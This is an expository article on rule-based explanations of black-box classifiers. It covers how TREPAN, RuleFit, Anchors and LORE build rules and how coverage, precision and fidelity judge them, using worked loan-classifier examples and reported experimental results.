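# Rule-based explanations of black-box classifiers: TREPAN, RuleFit, Anchors and the problem of thresholds on continuous features

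## What does a rule say about a black box, and how is it judged?

A rule-based explanation describes the behaviour of a trained classifier with if-then statements, such as "if income is over 40,000 and age is under 30, refuse the loan". Researchers use these statements mostly for black boxes, models that nobody can read directly, such as neural networks or collections of hundreds of decision trees. (A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on the input, with a prediction at the end of each path, called a leaf.) *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) defines a black box as a predictor whose internals are either unknown or known but impossible for a human to interpret. The paper assumes only that one can enter feature values and read off the prediction as many times as one likes.

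Four methods come up often in this literature. TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, turns a whole neural network into one decision tree. RuleFit, from 2008, builds a predictive model out of many weighted rules. Anchors and LORE, both from 2018, explain one prediction at a time.

### Scores, labels and rules

Most classifiers first compute a score, often a probability, and then convert it into a category, called the label. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, write this as a scoring function whose sign gives the label, positive for one class and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. An applicant barely past the boundary and one far past it have very different scores but the same label, so a rule that concludes "approve" treats them alike.

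A rule consists of conditions joined by "and", followed by a prediction. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old without a job who is refused a loan of 10,000. The rule for the refusal applies when the applicant is at most 25, has no job and asks for more than 5,000. The numbers 25 and 5,000 are cut-points, also called thresholds, where a condition on a continuous feature switches between false and true. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) write each condition as an indicator that equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The rule is the product of these indicators, so it equals 1 only when every condition holds. For a continuous feature, the indicator equals 1 when the value lies in a given interval. If the interval spans the feature's whole range, the indicator is always 1 and has no effect on the product.

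These rules are crisp, meaning that each condition is either fully true or fully false. In fuzzy rules, a condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. On continuous features, a crisp rule defines a box with sides parallel to the feature axes, possibly unbounded in some directions.

The rule applies only to inputs inside the box, though people tend to read "if" as "only if". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a classifier of film reviews with the rule that a sentence containing both "not" and "bad" gets a positive label. A sentence that lacks one of the two words may still get a positive label, and the rule doesn't help predict whether it will. Likewise, a 35-year-old who reads the loan rule at the top of this section learns nothing about their own application.

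### A loan classifier with two features

Suppose income and savings are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a classifier approves a loan when their sum exceeds 1. Its score could be the sum minus 1. If we plot income and savings on the two axes of a square, the decision boundary is the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the classifier approves the half of the applicants above it. A classifier this simple needs no explanation, but it lets us calculate every quantity of interest by hand.

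Two numbers describe how good a rule is. Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule. Precision is the share of those inputs to which the black box gives the rule's prediction. With x a randomly drawn input and R a rule:

coverage(R) = P(x satisfies R)

precision(R) = P(the black box gives x the prediction of R, given that x satisfies R)

Half the applicants satisfy the rule "if income is over 0.5, approve", so its coverage is 0.5. The black box approves an applicant with income i when savings exceed 1 − i, which happens with probability i. The rule's precision is therefore the average of i between 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75, so the black box refuses a quarter of the applicants who satisfy the rule.

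Adding a second condition gives the rule "if income is over 0.5 and savings are over 0.5, approve". A quarter of the applicants satisfy it, and for all of them income and savings sum to more than 1, so coverage is 0.25 and precision is 1. The extra condition removed every mistake but halved the number of people to whom the rule applies. The empty rule, "approve", is the other extreme. It has no conditions, so its coverage is 1, and its precision is 0.5.

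Precision in this sense measures agreement with the black box, not with actual outcomes. If the classifier is wrong about who repays, a rule with precision 1 repeats its errors.

### The same rule on different applicants

Both formulas contain a P, and it matters a great deal which distribution it stands for. Keep the classifier and the rule "income over 0.5" exactly as they are, and change only the applicants. If savings run from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, precision drops from 0.75 to 0.5. If every applicant's savings happen to equal their income, precision rises to 1. Coverage stays at 0.5 throughout. The two-condition rule does even worse in the population with low savings, where nobody satisfies it: coverage is 0 and precision is zero divided by zero. (*The Shape of Explanations* (2023), a theoretical treatment of rule-based explanations, sets the value to 0 in that case.)

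Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials if people use the system in North America, but not if they use it in Australia. Someone who moves a model to a new setting may therefore have to measure its explanations again, even though neither the model nor the explanations have changed.

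Explanation methods often add a distribution of their own. Anchors queries the black box on altered versions of the input, drawn from what Ribeiro and colleagues call a perturbation distribution. For tabular data, they hold the features in the rule fixed and sample the rest of the row as a whole from a validation dataset. They define both precision and coverage under this distribution. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) instead describes precision as a share of the perturbed neighbours and coverage as a count over the entire dataset. On that reading, the two figures refer to different populations, so their product is no longer the share of all inputs that the rule covers and gets right.

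The dependence on the data can also produce empty explanations. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) ran Anchors with a precision target of 95% and counted the features in each explanation. The mean was 1.24 for classified inputs on a dataset of spam emails, but 0.19 on credit-card data and 0.16 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A mean of 0.19 implies that at least four in five explanations contained no conditions. The paper attributes this to very unbalanced data, where one class is so common that the empty rule often reaches 95% precision. A high precision is therefore not very informative unless it is compared with the precision of the empty rule.

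### Fidelity, length and stability

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation's prediction agrees with the black box. Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They measure fidelity on test examples and distinguish it from accuracy, which is agreement with the true classes. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) uses the same definition for sets of rules.

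A single rule has no fidelity over all inputs until someone says what to predict outside the box. Add "otherwise refuse" to both loan rules and each agrees with the classifier on 75% of applicants. They go wrong in different ways, though. "Income over 0.5" approves an eighth of all applicants against the classifier's refusal and refuses another eighth whom it would approve. The two-condition rule never approves anyone wrongly and refuses a quarter of all applicants whom the classifier would approve. Fidelity cannot tell these two apart, while precision and coverage can. (Neither rule gets past 75%, since the boundary is slanted and the sides of a box are not.)

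Papers use "fidelity" for different quantities, so two that both report a fidelity of 0.95 may well have measured different things. *The Shape of Explanations* uses it for what most papers on Anchors call precision, and calls any rule with less than 100% fidelity a "fuzzy explanation", a term unrelated to fuzzy rules. Dasgupta and colleagues show that precision is the same quantity as their "local sufficiency". Guidotti and colleagues report one fidelity on the artificial inputs that trained their local tree and a second, "l-fidelity", on the subset of those inputs that the rule covers. They compute both as an F1 score, a standard average of two error measures, instead of the share of agreements. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents another rule-based method, also uses F1 and enters a 0 whenever a method fails to produce an explanation.

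Length is the number of conditions in a rule. For a tree or a set of rules, the number of leaves or rules also matters, because twenty short rules are still a lot to read. Length is a rough proxy for how easily people understand the explanation. Craven and Shavlik say that comprehensibility is hard to measure and count a tree's internal nodes and the symbols in its tests instead. Counting conventions also vary. One of the Anchors rules that Ribeiro and colleagues show for a lending dataset predicts a good loan when the credit score is between 649 and 699 and the amount is between 5,400 and 10,000 dollars. This rule has four cut-points on two features. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* counts distinct features, so it would record a length of 2.

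Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the method is run again. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, measure the first kind as the largest ratio, among inputs near x, of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, so a large ratio means an unstable explanation. Applying this to rules requires a definition of change. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* compares the wording, for example by how many features two explanations share. This can overstate the difference between rules that use different features but cover nearly the same people, and understate it when rules use the same features with cut-points far apart.

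The loan classifier shows how explanations can be unstable even without randomness. An applicant with income 0.51 and savings 0.6 satisfies the two-condition rule. If the income drops to 0.49, the classifier still approves the applicant by a comfortable margin, but the rule no longer applies and the approval needs a different one.

### Which methods are local?

A global explanation describes the black box over all inputs, and a local one gives the reasons for a single prediction. Many methods of both kinds use a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the black box either everywhere or only near one input. According to Guidotti and colleagues, LORE, Anchors and earlier local methods rest on the intuition that a decision boundary can be very complicated as a whole but simple close to any given point. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even the local behaviour of a model can be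 extremely non-linear.

| Method | What it produces | Scope by design | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | One decision tree for the whole black box | Global | Surrogate |
| RuleFit | A weighted sum of rules | Global | Predictive model first; a surrogate if someone fits it to a black box's outputs |
| Anchors | One rule for one prediction | Local | Explanation found by querying the black box |
| LORE | A small tree around one input, which yields a rule and counterfactual rules | Local | Local surrogate |

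A counterfactual rule gives conditions under which the answer would flip. Guidotti and colleagues list two for the 22-year-old borrower: being over 25 and asking for at most 5,000, or working as a clerk and owning a car.

TREPAN and RuleFit are global methods whose output can be read locally, for one input. With a tree, the reader follows the path from the root to the leaf where the input lands. Dasgupta and colleagues accept such a path as a local explanation even when the tree is too large to understand as a whole. Both methods often appear in lists of local methods, which misdescribes how they work. *Interpretable Diagnostics with SHAP-Rule* (Khalyasmaa, Matrenin and Eroshenko, 2025), for instance, discusses both as local rule-based explanation.

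With RuleFit, the reader ranks the rules by their influence on a particular prediction. Friedman and Popescu define the influence of a rule at input x as |a| · |r(x) − s|, where a is the rule's weight, r(x) is 1 if x satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and s is the share of training inputs that satisfy it. A rule with weight 2 that holds for a tenth of the training data has influence 1.8 on an input that satisfies it and 0.2 on any other. The ranking changes with the input, but the model stays the same and was not built with special emphasis on inputs near x.

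Bodria and colleagues classify TREPAN as global, LORE as local, Anchors as both, and RuleFit as an intrinsically interpretable model that serves both purposes. They also mark TREPAN as specific to neural networks, which seems too narrow, because Craven and Shavlik only query the network and note that the algorithm could extract trees from other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. The global label for Anchors presumably reflects a side experiment that *CFIRE* (2025) mentions, in which Ribeiro and colleagues picked several local rules to describe a model jointly, though each of those rules still starts from one prediction.

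The fair measure depends on whether an explanation is global or local. A global tree classifies every input, so fidelity suits it. A local rule can leave most inputs uncovered, so a comparison that ignores coverage will make it look better than it is. *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers* (Tekin, 2026) reports full-coverage surrogates and local methods separately. In its experiments, the rules from Anchors covered 22.8% of the test samples on average.

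## How does TREPAN turn a trained network into a decision tree?

In the mid-1990s, neural networks often predicted better than decision trees, but people could not read what the networks had learned. Most existing methods for extracting rules used a network's weights and restricted its architecture or training. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, the thesis that describes TREPAN in full, Craven (1996) also notes that many methods assumed each internal unit was either fully on or fully off, that many accepted only discrete features, and that the rule sets tended to grow with the network even when it had learned nothing more complicated.

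Craven and Shavlik ignored the network's weights and treated extraction as a learning problem. A learning algorithm normally gets a fixed set of labelled examples, but here the function to be learned is the network's own, so the network can label any input, including invented ones. They call the network the oracle.

Ordinary tree learning runs short of data at the lower splits because each split divides the examples among the branches. A tree grown from 300 patients may have only a dozen left for choosing a lower split. TREPAN avoids this by using the network as an oracle, generating more inputs that would reach the same place in the tree and querying the network for their labels. An earlier algorithm by the same researchers used queries about whether every input in a region gets the same label. Craven dropped these queries because they are hard to answer for networks with several layers,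 while almost any model can label a single input.

### Where the new inputs come from

TREPAN models each feature's distribution from the training data and draws inputs from these models. Craven chose this over uniform sampling because a small tree often cannot match the network everywhere, and it should at least match where real inputs fall. For a discrete feature, TREPAN uses the observed frequencies. For a continuous feature, it centres a bell curve of width 1/√m on each of the m training values and averages the curves.

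TREPAN samples each feature separately, which can produce examples such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. To reduce this problem, it re-estimates the feature distributions at lower nodes, using only the training examples that reach them, and keeps the new estimates if they differ significantly from those higher in the tree.

New inputs must also satisfy every test on the way to the node. Below the test "income over 0.5" in the loan example, TREPAN draws incomes between 0.5 and 1 and savings between 0 and 1. Sampling is harder when a test can be satisfied in more than one way. In Craven's example, x₁ is uniform between 0.4 and 1, x₂ is true half the time, and the node requires x₁ below 0.6 or x₂ true. These conditions have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2, so TREPAN picks one of them to enforce, with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, and draws the other feature freely. The result only approximates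 the joint distribution given the constraints, although Craven describes it as a sample from that distribution. TREPAN draws too many inputs that satisfy more conditions than the node requires. Both conditions hold in 40% of its draws, compared with 25% under the exact distribution.

### Growing the tree

TREPAN starts with a single leaf and repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test. It expands the leaf n with the highest value of

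f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that the tree currently gets wrong at that leaf. A leaf with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.04, and one with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands the small, unfaithful leaf first.

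Before choosing a test, TREPAN collects at least 1,000 inputs at the node in the original paper, and at least 10,000 in the thesis. It then compares candidate tests by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the network's label. (The paper used a variant, the gain ratio.) For a continuous feature, TREPAN sorts the values of the training examples at the node and takes the midpoint between neighbours with different labels. If the network refuses an applicant with income 0.46 and approves the next one up, at 0.50, then 0.48 becomes a candidate cut-point. TREPAN can ignore the other midpoints because information gain always peaks between examples with different labels. The generated inputs help TREPAN choose among the candidates but, by Craven's description, do not add any, so the training data limits how fine the cut-points can be.

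A node remains a leaf if it almost certainly contains a single label. To decide this, TREPAN looks for

m = z²(1 − ε) / ε

inputs that all have the same label, where ε is the tolerated share of other labels and z is the normal-distribution value for the chosen confidence. With ε at 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 52 inputs. When the decision boundary is slanted, some leaves always straddle it, and growth ends at a size limit instead: 15 internal nodes in the paper and 31 in the thesis. The thesis version also sets aside some training data and returns whichever tree in the growing sequence has the highest fidelity on it. Lastly, TREPAN merges any subtree whose leaves all predict the same class.

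### Tests that count conditions

A test in TREPAN can combine several conditions into an m-of-n test, which holds when at least m of its n conditions hold. For example, "2 of {a, b, c}" means "a and b, or a and c, or b and c". TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, keeping m the same or raising it by one. It keeps the two best candidate tests at each step and accepts an addition only if it significantly changes how the test divides the inputs. Each condition on a continuous feature takes its cut-point from the same list of midpoints.

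Counting how many conditions hold can help with a slanted boundary. For example, the loan classifier could have a third feature, collateral, also uniform between 0 and 1, and approve when the three values sum to more than 1.5. Half of all applicants pass the test "at least 2 of: income over 0.5, savings over 0.5, collateral over 0.5". Of those who pass, a quarter exceed 0.5 on all three features, and the classifier approves all of them. The other three-quarters exceed it on exactly two, and the classifier approves five-sixths of them. The precision of "approve" is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 5/6 = 0.875. By symmetry, "otherwise refuse" is right equally often, so fidelity is 87.5%.

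The conjunction "all three over 0.5, otherwise refuse" has a fidelity of 62.5%. Lowering all three cut-points to 0.25 raises this to 78%, the best a single conjunction can achieve here. The boundary is slanted because a high value on one feature can make up for a low value on another. A conjunction doesn't allow this, because one failed condition fails the whole rule. Counting how many conditions hold allows some compensation, but the resulting region is made of three overlapping boxes, so its sides don't slant. A tree with ordinary one-condition tests could describe the same region, but it would need five internal nodes instead of one.

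The benefit depends on having several features that can compensate for each other. With only income and savings, "at least 2 of 2" is a conjunction again. It would help to count a very high income twice, using "over 0.5" and "over 0.8" as separate conditions, but Craven forbids a test in which one condition implies another. (The tree for exchange rates printed in the thesis seems to break this ban, with "below 0.39" and "below 0.16" on the same Swiss franc feature.)

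### The original experiments

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, two programs that learn trees from the true labels. C4.5 is widely used and tests one feature at a time, while ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests. The four tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence (promoters and protein-coding regions) and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. In the table, a "symbol" is one condition, so a 4-of-10 test counts as ten symbols.

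| Dataset | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C4.5 | Accuracy: ID2-of-3 | Accuracy: TREPAN | Fidelity: TREPAN | Internal nodes: C4.5 / ID2-of-3 / TREPAN | Symbols: C4.5 / ID2-of-3 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 15.7 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 48.8 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 12.6 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 47.5 / 23.8 |
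| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 66.0 / 10.0 | 155.0 / 455.3 / 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 19.2 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 77.3 / 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees predicted the true classes better than both baselines on every dataset, although the advantage on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had the fewest internal nodes, but on promoters they contained twice as many symbols as C4.5's trees. Craven chose these problems because networks do better than trees on them, so the accuracy figures do not show how well TREPAN would do on an arbitrary dataset.

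These results provide very little evidence about thresholds. Three of the four datasets have no continuous features. The heart data has five, but the representative heart tree in the thesis uses none of them.

One of the more relevant experiments in Craven's 1996 thesis used a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark from 69 features, 48 of them continuous. TREPAN had to describe when the network forecast a rise. The first test in the tree brought fidelity to nearly 80%, and later tests barely improved it. Even so, simulated trading on the tree's forecasts earned almost the same profit as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation is that the network's scores cluster around zero, so its label flips often, and the tree misses many small flips but matches the network when it predicts a large move.

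A network that controlled elevators provides similar evidence. In each situation, it estimated the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, then chose the option with the higher value. A tree with four internal nodes made the same choice in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Nearly all the disagreements occurred where the two values were about equal. Such disagreements do little harm in elevator control, but in lending they could change whether an applicant gets a loan.

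Craven also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Without m-of-n tests, trees with the same number of nodes were less faithful on most of six datasets, though this comparison favours m-of-n trees because their nodes hold more conditions. Uniform sampling clearly lowered fidelity on three datasets, and so did using no generated inputs. But on data about telephone faults, TREPAN did considerably better without generated inputs, because the features depend on each other in many ways and sampling them separately produced misleading combinations. Neither the best-first order nor the node-by-node distributions made much difference to fidelity.

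### Reading one path

A single path through a tree can be read as an explanation. The heart tree in the thesis first tests whether a patient meets at least 4 of 10 conditions, including being female, having no angina during exercise, and having a normal resting electrocardiogram. If so, it predicts no disease. If not, and the result of a further exercise test is abnormal, it predicts disease.

The first of these paths contains one test, but it is not a short rule. Excluding impossible combinations, there are 155 ways to choose four of the ten conditions, and each gives a conjunction that leads to "no disease". The explanation for a particular patient can list the conditions she meets, but it should also mention the rest of the test, because a patient who meets six conditions could stop meeting any two of them without changing the prediction.

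The tree may also disagree with the network about this patient, even if its overall fidelity is high. A tree's fidelity is the average of its leaves' fidelities, weighted by the share of inputs that reach each leaf. Suppose a tree has a fidelity of 95%, but one leaf, reached by 5% of inputs, agrees with the network only half the time. The remaining leaves then average 97.4%, and the bad leaf can't be detected from the overall figure. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. TREPAN already estimates fidelity at each node, so it could report the leaf's fidelity next to the explanation.

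Even the leaf's fidelity is an average. In the two-feature loan example, the leaf "income over 0.5, approve" has a fidelity of 75%, but the classifier approves 95% of applicants with an income of 0.95 and only 51% of those with 0.51. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite sample from equality on every input, and only the latter rules out disagreement on inputs that nobody has checked.

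Querying the network is an easy way to check whether the tree gives the same label for a particular input. If it does, the tree's path at least explains the network's actual answer, though the network may have reached it by other means. Matching a model's predictions is a separate goal from matching its use of features. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of summarising random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. In two of its simulations, the method that best reproduced which features the forest used was also the worst at reproducing the forest's predictions.

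### Later extraction of trees

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also query the model along each path but draw the inputs differently. They fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data. Features are independent within each component, but the mixture can represent dependencies that TREPAN's separate distributions mostly miss. To sample inside the box of inputs that reach a node, the algorithm weights each component by the probability it assigns to the box, picks one using those weights, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve inside the box. Each split uses one feature and one cut-point, with no m-of-n tests.

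Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree can still differ from the black box, because a tree of fixed size can't follow a slanted boundary exactly. In the 2017 experiments, the method beat CART, a standard tree learner, on all 12 problems, though sometimes by very little. Its F1 score was 0.957 against CART's 0.945 for a forest trained on breast-cancer data, and 0.900 against 0.818 for one trained on prostate-cancer data. The paper does not compare the method with TREPAN.

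The trees also varied from run to run. With 20,000 samples per split, two trees extracted from the same diabetes model shared an average of 67% of their nodes, where a shared node had to have the same feature and cut-point. The figure was 25% for born-again trees, an older method that also generates inputs. But the extracted trees were still useful. Among 46 graduate students, 91% correctly worked out from the tree which patients a certain part of the model applied to, against 65% for a comparable question about a list of rules. One tree also showed that the diabetes model gave some older patients a lower risk if they had unrelated diagnoses such as a nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor more recently.

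VIPER, a 2018 method for extracting trees from systems that choose actions, concentrates on states where a mistake would greatly reduce the expected reward. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) gives its weight for a state s as V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V is the expected reward from that state and Q is the expected reward after taking action a. The weight is therefore the expected loss of reward from taking the worst action. This directly addresses what Craven observed with the elevators, but a small tree is still not sufficient for every task. In the experiments of *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's trees matched the original network at balancing a pole on a cart, but scored 164 against the network's 283 at landing a simulated spacecraft. At the other extreme, *ReShap* (2026) reports a tree with only one leaf. The game-playing system behind it had taken the same action in all 173,506 recorded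 steps, so the tree matches the record perfectly without any conditions.

Much recent work fits the tree without generating extra inputs. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about explanations, builds a global surrogate by labelling the training data with a neural network's predictions and fitting a tree of depth three to those labels. Mairhöfer and colleagues include the same approach among the 12 methods they compare and find that none is best for every purpose.

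Recent work uses queries again, but a language model chooses them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra query 32 models of stroke outcomes and write a formula to imitate each one. The formulas reproduced the models' continuous scores, not just their labels, with a mean R² of 0.976 (1 would be a perfect match). They combine straight-line pieces and products of features instead of if-then tests, and the median formula has 128 terms. An analyst's formula with 42 terms reached 0.959. Both did worst on the neural networks, where the language model averaged 0.941 and the analyst 0.925.

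## How does RuleFit combine rules, and why does it add linear terms?

In RuleFit, many rules can apply to the same input, and the prediction is the sum of their weights, whereas a tree uses a single path for each prediction. Friedman and Popescu wanted a model about as accurate as a large collection of trees, but made of parts that people can read.

### Growing the rules and weighting them

In the first stage, RuleFit grows a few hundred small trees, each fitted to a random sample of the training data and each correcting a little of the error left by the earlier trees. Every node except the root, whether internal or leaf, then becomes a rule whose conditions are the tests on the path from the root to that node. A tree with t leaves therefore yields 2(t − 1) rules. Friedman and Popescu vary the tree size randomly around an average of four leaves, so 333 trees yield about 2,000 rules. If every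 tree had only two leaves, each rule would have one condition, and no rule could represent an interaction, such as the effect of income depending on savings.

The second stage fits a weighted sum:

F(x) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖ · rₖ(x) + Σⱼ bⱼ · lⱼ(xⱼ)

Here rₖ(x) is the 0-or-1 indicator for rule k, and lⱼ(xⱼ) is a clipped version of feature j, explained below. The weights are the ones that minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ · (Σₖ |aₖ| + Σⱼ |bⱼ|)

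The first part is the total error on the training data, measured for example by squared error. The second is the lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and pushes many weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer terms, and Friedman and Popescu choose its value by testing on held-out data. They report that 80% to 90% of the weights usually end up at zero, but many terms can still remain. Their model of house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods kept 215 terms, for a dataset with 13 features.

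The penalty disadvantages rules that cover almost none or almost all of the data. Such a rule has the same value for nearly every example, so it needs a large weight to have much effect, and the penalty grows with the weight. Friedman and Popescu could have rescaled the rules to remove this disadvantage but chose not to, because these rules depend on a handful of training examples.

### Why add linear terms?

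Friedman and Popescu add a linear term for each original feature because linear functions are among the hardest for rules to approximate. Rules need many small steps to approximate a steady slope, and a small or noisy dataset may not be enough to estimate them all. Even when it is, the result is a long list of rules that matter about equally, which is hard to interpret.

RuleFit first clips each feature, typically at its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, so that a few extreme values can't dominate the slope. It also rescales each feature, because the lasso penalty depends on units. Income in dollars needs a far smaller weight than income in thousands of dollars, so it would be penalized less. After rescaling, each linear term has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is about the average for a rule if coverage is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 (the exact average is π/8, or about 0.39). The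 lasso therefore penalizes a linear term and a typical rule about equally for the same effect on the prediction.

Linear terms are ideal for the two-feature loan example. With weights of 1 on income and savings and an intercept of −1, they give the decision boundary exactly, without any rules. Clipping changes the label of fewer than one applicant in a thousand, all in two corners of the square. By symmetry, the lasso shrinks both weights equally, which leaves the boundary in place.

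Rules alone can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. Suppose each rule has the form "income over a and savings over b", and the model approves anyone who satisfies at least one rule. With the best possible cut-points, five rules agree with the classifier on 95% of applicants, but it takes 25 rules to reach 99%.

How much linear terms help on other problems depends on the data. In one of the 2008 simulations, the outcome depended linearly on 30 features and highly nonlinearly on five others. Linear terms alone did worst, rules alone did somewhat better, and the combination did best. Friedman and Popescu say they constructed this example to show the advantage of combining the two. On 100 other simulated problems, most of them highly nonlinear, adding linear terms made almost no difference. They expect the largest gains when many continuous features each have a nearly linear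 effect.

Two further experiments in the 2008 paper compare the full model with simpler ones, measuring error relative to always predicting the median. On simulated data, the error was 0.49 for the full model, 0.61 when each rule could have only one condition, and 0.69 with linear terms alone. On the Boston data, the figures were 0.33, 0.37 and 0.49. Adding rules to linear terms clearly reduced the error in both experiments, but the paper has no rules-only result for Boston to show how much the linear terms add. Nalenz and Villani (2017), in *Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization*, tested this for HorseRule, their variant of RuleFit. Removing its linear terms raised the error only slightly, both on the Boston data and on a dataset about diamonds. Linear terms may therefore matter more for keeping the model short than for accuracy.

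The fitted slopes can also understate a feature's full effect. In the simulation with an error of 0.49, the true outcome fell by 2.5 for each unit of one feature, but the fitted slope was only −0.81, about a third of the true effect. Since the model as a whole was fairly accurate, the rules presumably supplied the rest.

### How much does each term matter?

As described earlier, a rule with weight a and coverage s has an influence, or importance, of |a| · |r(x) − s| at input x. Friedman and Popescu also average this over the training data, as a root mean square, which gives

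global importance = |a| · √(s(1 − s))

For a linear term with slope b, the global importance is |b| times the standard deviation of the clipped feature. The importance at x is |b| times the distance between the feature's value at x and its mean. For both rules and linear terms, the importance at x is how much the prediction would change if we deleted the term and adjusted the intercept to keep the average prediction unchanged.

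Suppose a lender uses the score from the loan example but subtracts 0.4 for applicants with income over 0.5 and savings under 0.2. A RuleFit model can represent this with two linear terms and one rule:

F = −1 + income + savings − 0.4 · r

A tenth of applicants satisfy the rule, so its global importance is 0.4 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.12. Ignoring the clipping, income and savings each have a global importance of 0.29. An applicant with income 0.9 and savings 0.15 has a score of −0.35 and is refused. For this applicant, the importance is 0.40 for income, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the rule, and 0.35 for savings. The rule's importance is three times its global value, and deleting the rule would turn the refusal into a narrow approval.

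Income ranks first even though a high income counted in the applicant's favour, because importance has no sign. An explanation of a refusal should restore the signs, which gives contributions of +0.40 for income, −0.36 for the rule and −0.35 for savings. These add up to −0.31, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score of −0.04.

### Fitting RuleFit to a black box

To use RuleFit as a surrogate, one replaces the outcomes yᵢ with the black box's labels or, to keep more information, its scores. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach (2025)* similarly applies RuleFit to test cases in which autonomous systems behave differently from each other.

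Unlike the rules in the loan example, a RuleFit rule has no label as its conclusion and no stated precision. Its weight is the change in the score when the rule holds and all the other terms stay the same, which can be very different from how often the black box gives a certain answer when the rule holds. The original loan classifier, without the lender's deduction, refuses 80% of the applicants with income over 0.5 and savings under 0.2. But the model that reproduces this classifier exactly has only linear terms, so the weight of that rule is zero. One can measure a rule's precision afterwards by querying the black box, but the lasso doesn't select rules for their precision.

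In their 2026 comparison, Mairhöfer and colleagues fitted RuleFit to the predictions of random forests. Their software cannot take rules from an existing forest, so it grew new trees on the forest's predictions, and the resulting rules need not appear in the forest. On a simulated problem where the label depended on an exclusive-or of two features, RuleFit imitated the forest's predictions better than any other method, but the features it used were a poor match for those the forest used. It did badly on the two simulated problems with ten classes, and on the regression benchmarks it was one of the two worst methods at predicting the actual outcomes. But the comparison limited RuleFit to about nine conditions and linear terms in total, which handicaps a model that often keeps hundreds of terms.

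### When rules overlap

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare (2026)* names overlap as RuleFit's main drawback, because one patient can satisfy several rules that conflict. In a mild case from the Boston model, one rule adds 1,300 dollars to the predicted house price if homes average more than 6.64 rooms and nitric oxide is below 0.67. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* quotes this rule by itself to show how easy RuleFit is to read. But a second rule, with a cut-point of 6.62 rooms and the same limit on nitric oxide, adds another 2,260 dollars. Almost every neighbourhood that satisfies one rule satisfies both.

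Nalenz and Villani found a more extreme case when they fitted HorseRule to the same data. The two most important rules had weights of 24.1 and −21.9 and covered nearly the same neighbourhoods. Each rule appears to have an enormous effect when read separately, but their combined effect is 2.2, except in six neighbourhoods very close to employment centres, where only the first rule applies.

Such overlaps come from the way RuleFit generates its rules. The box of a parent node contains the boxes of its children, and trees grown on similar samples produce near-copies of each other's rules. The lasso can't choose well among copies. If two identical rules need a combined weight of 2, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the same predictions and the same penalty. With near-copies, a small change in the data can change which rule the lasso selects. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020),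 in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, consider this the main reason for RuleFit's instability. Even on unchanged data, repeated runs give quite different lists of rules, because the trees are random.

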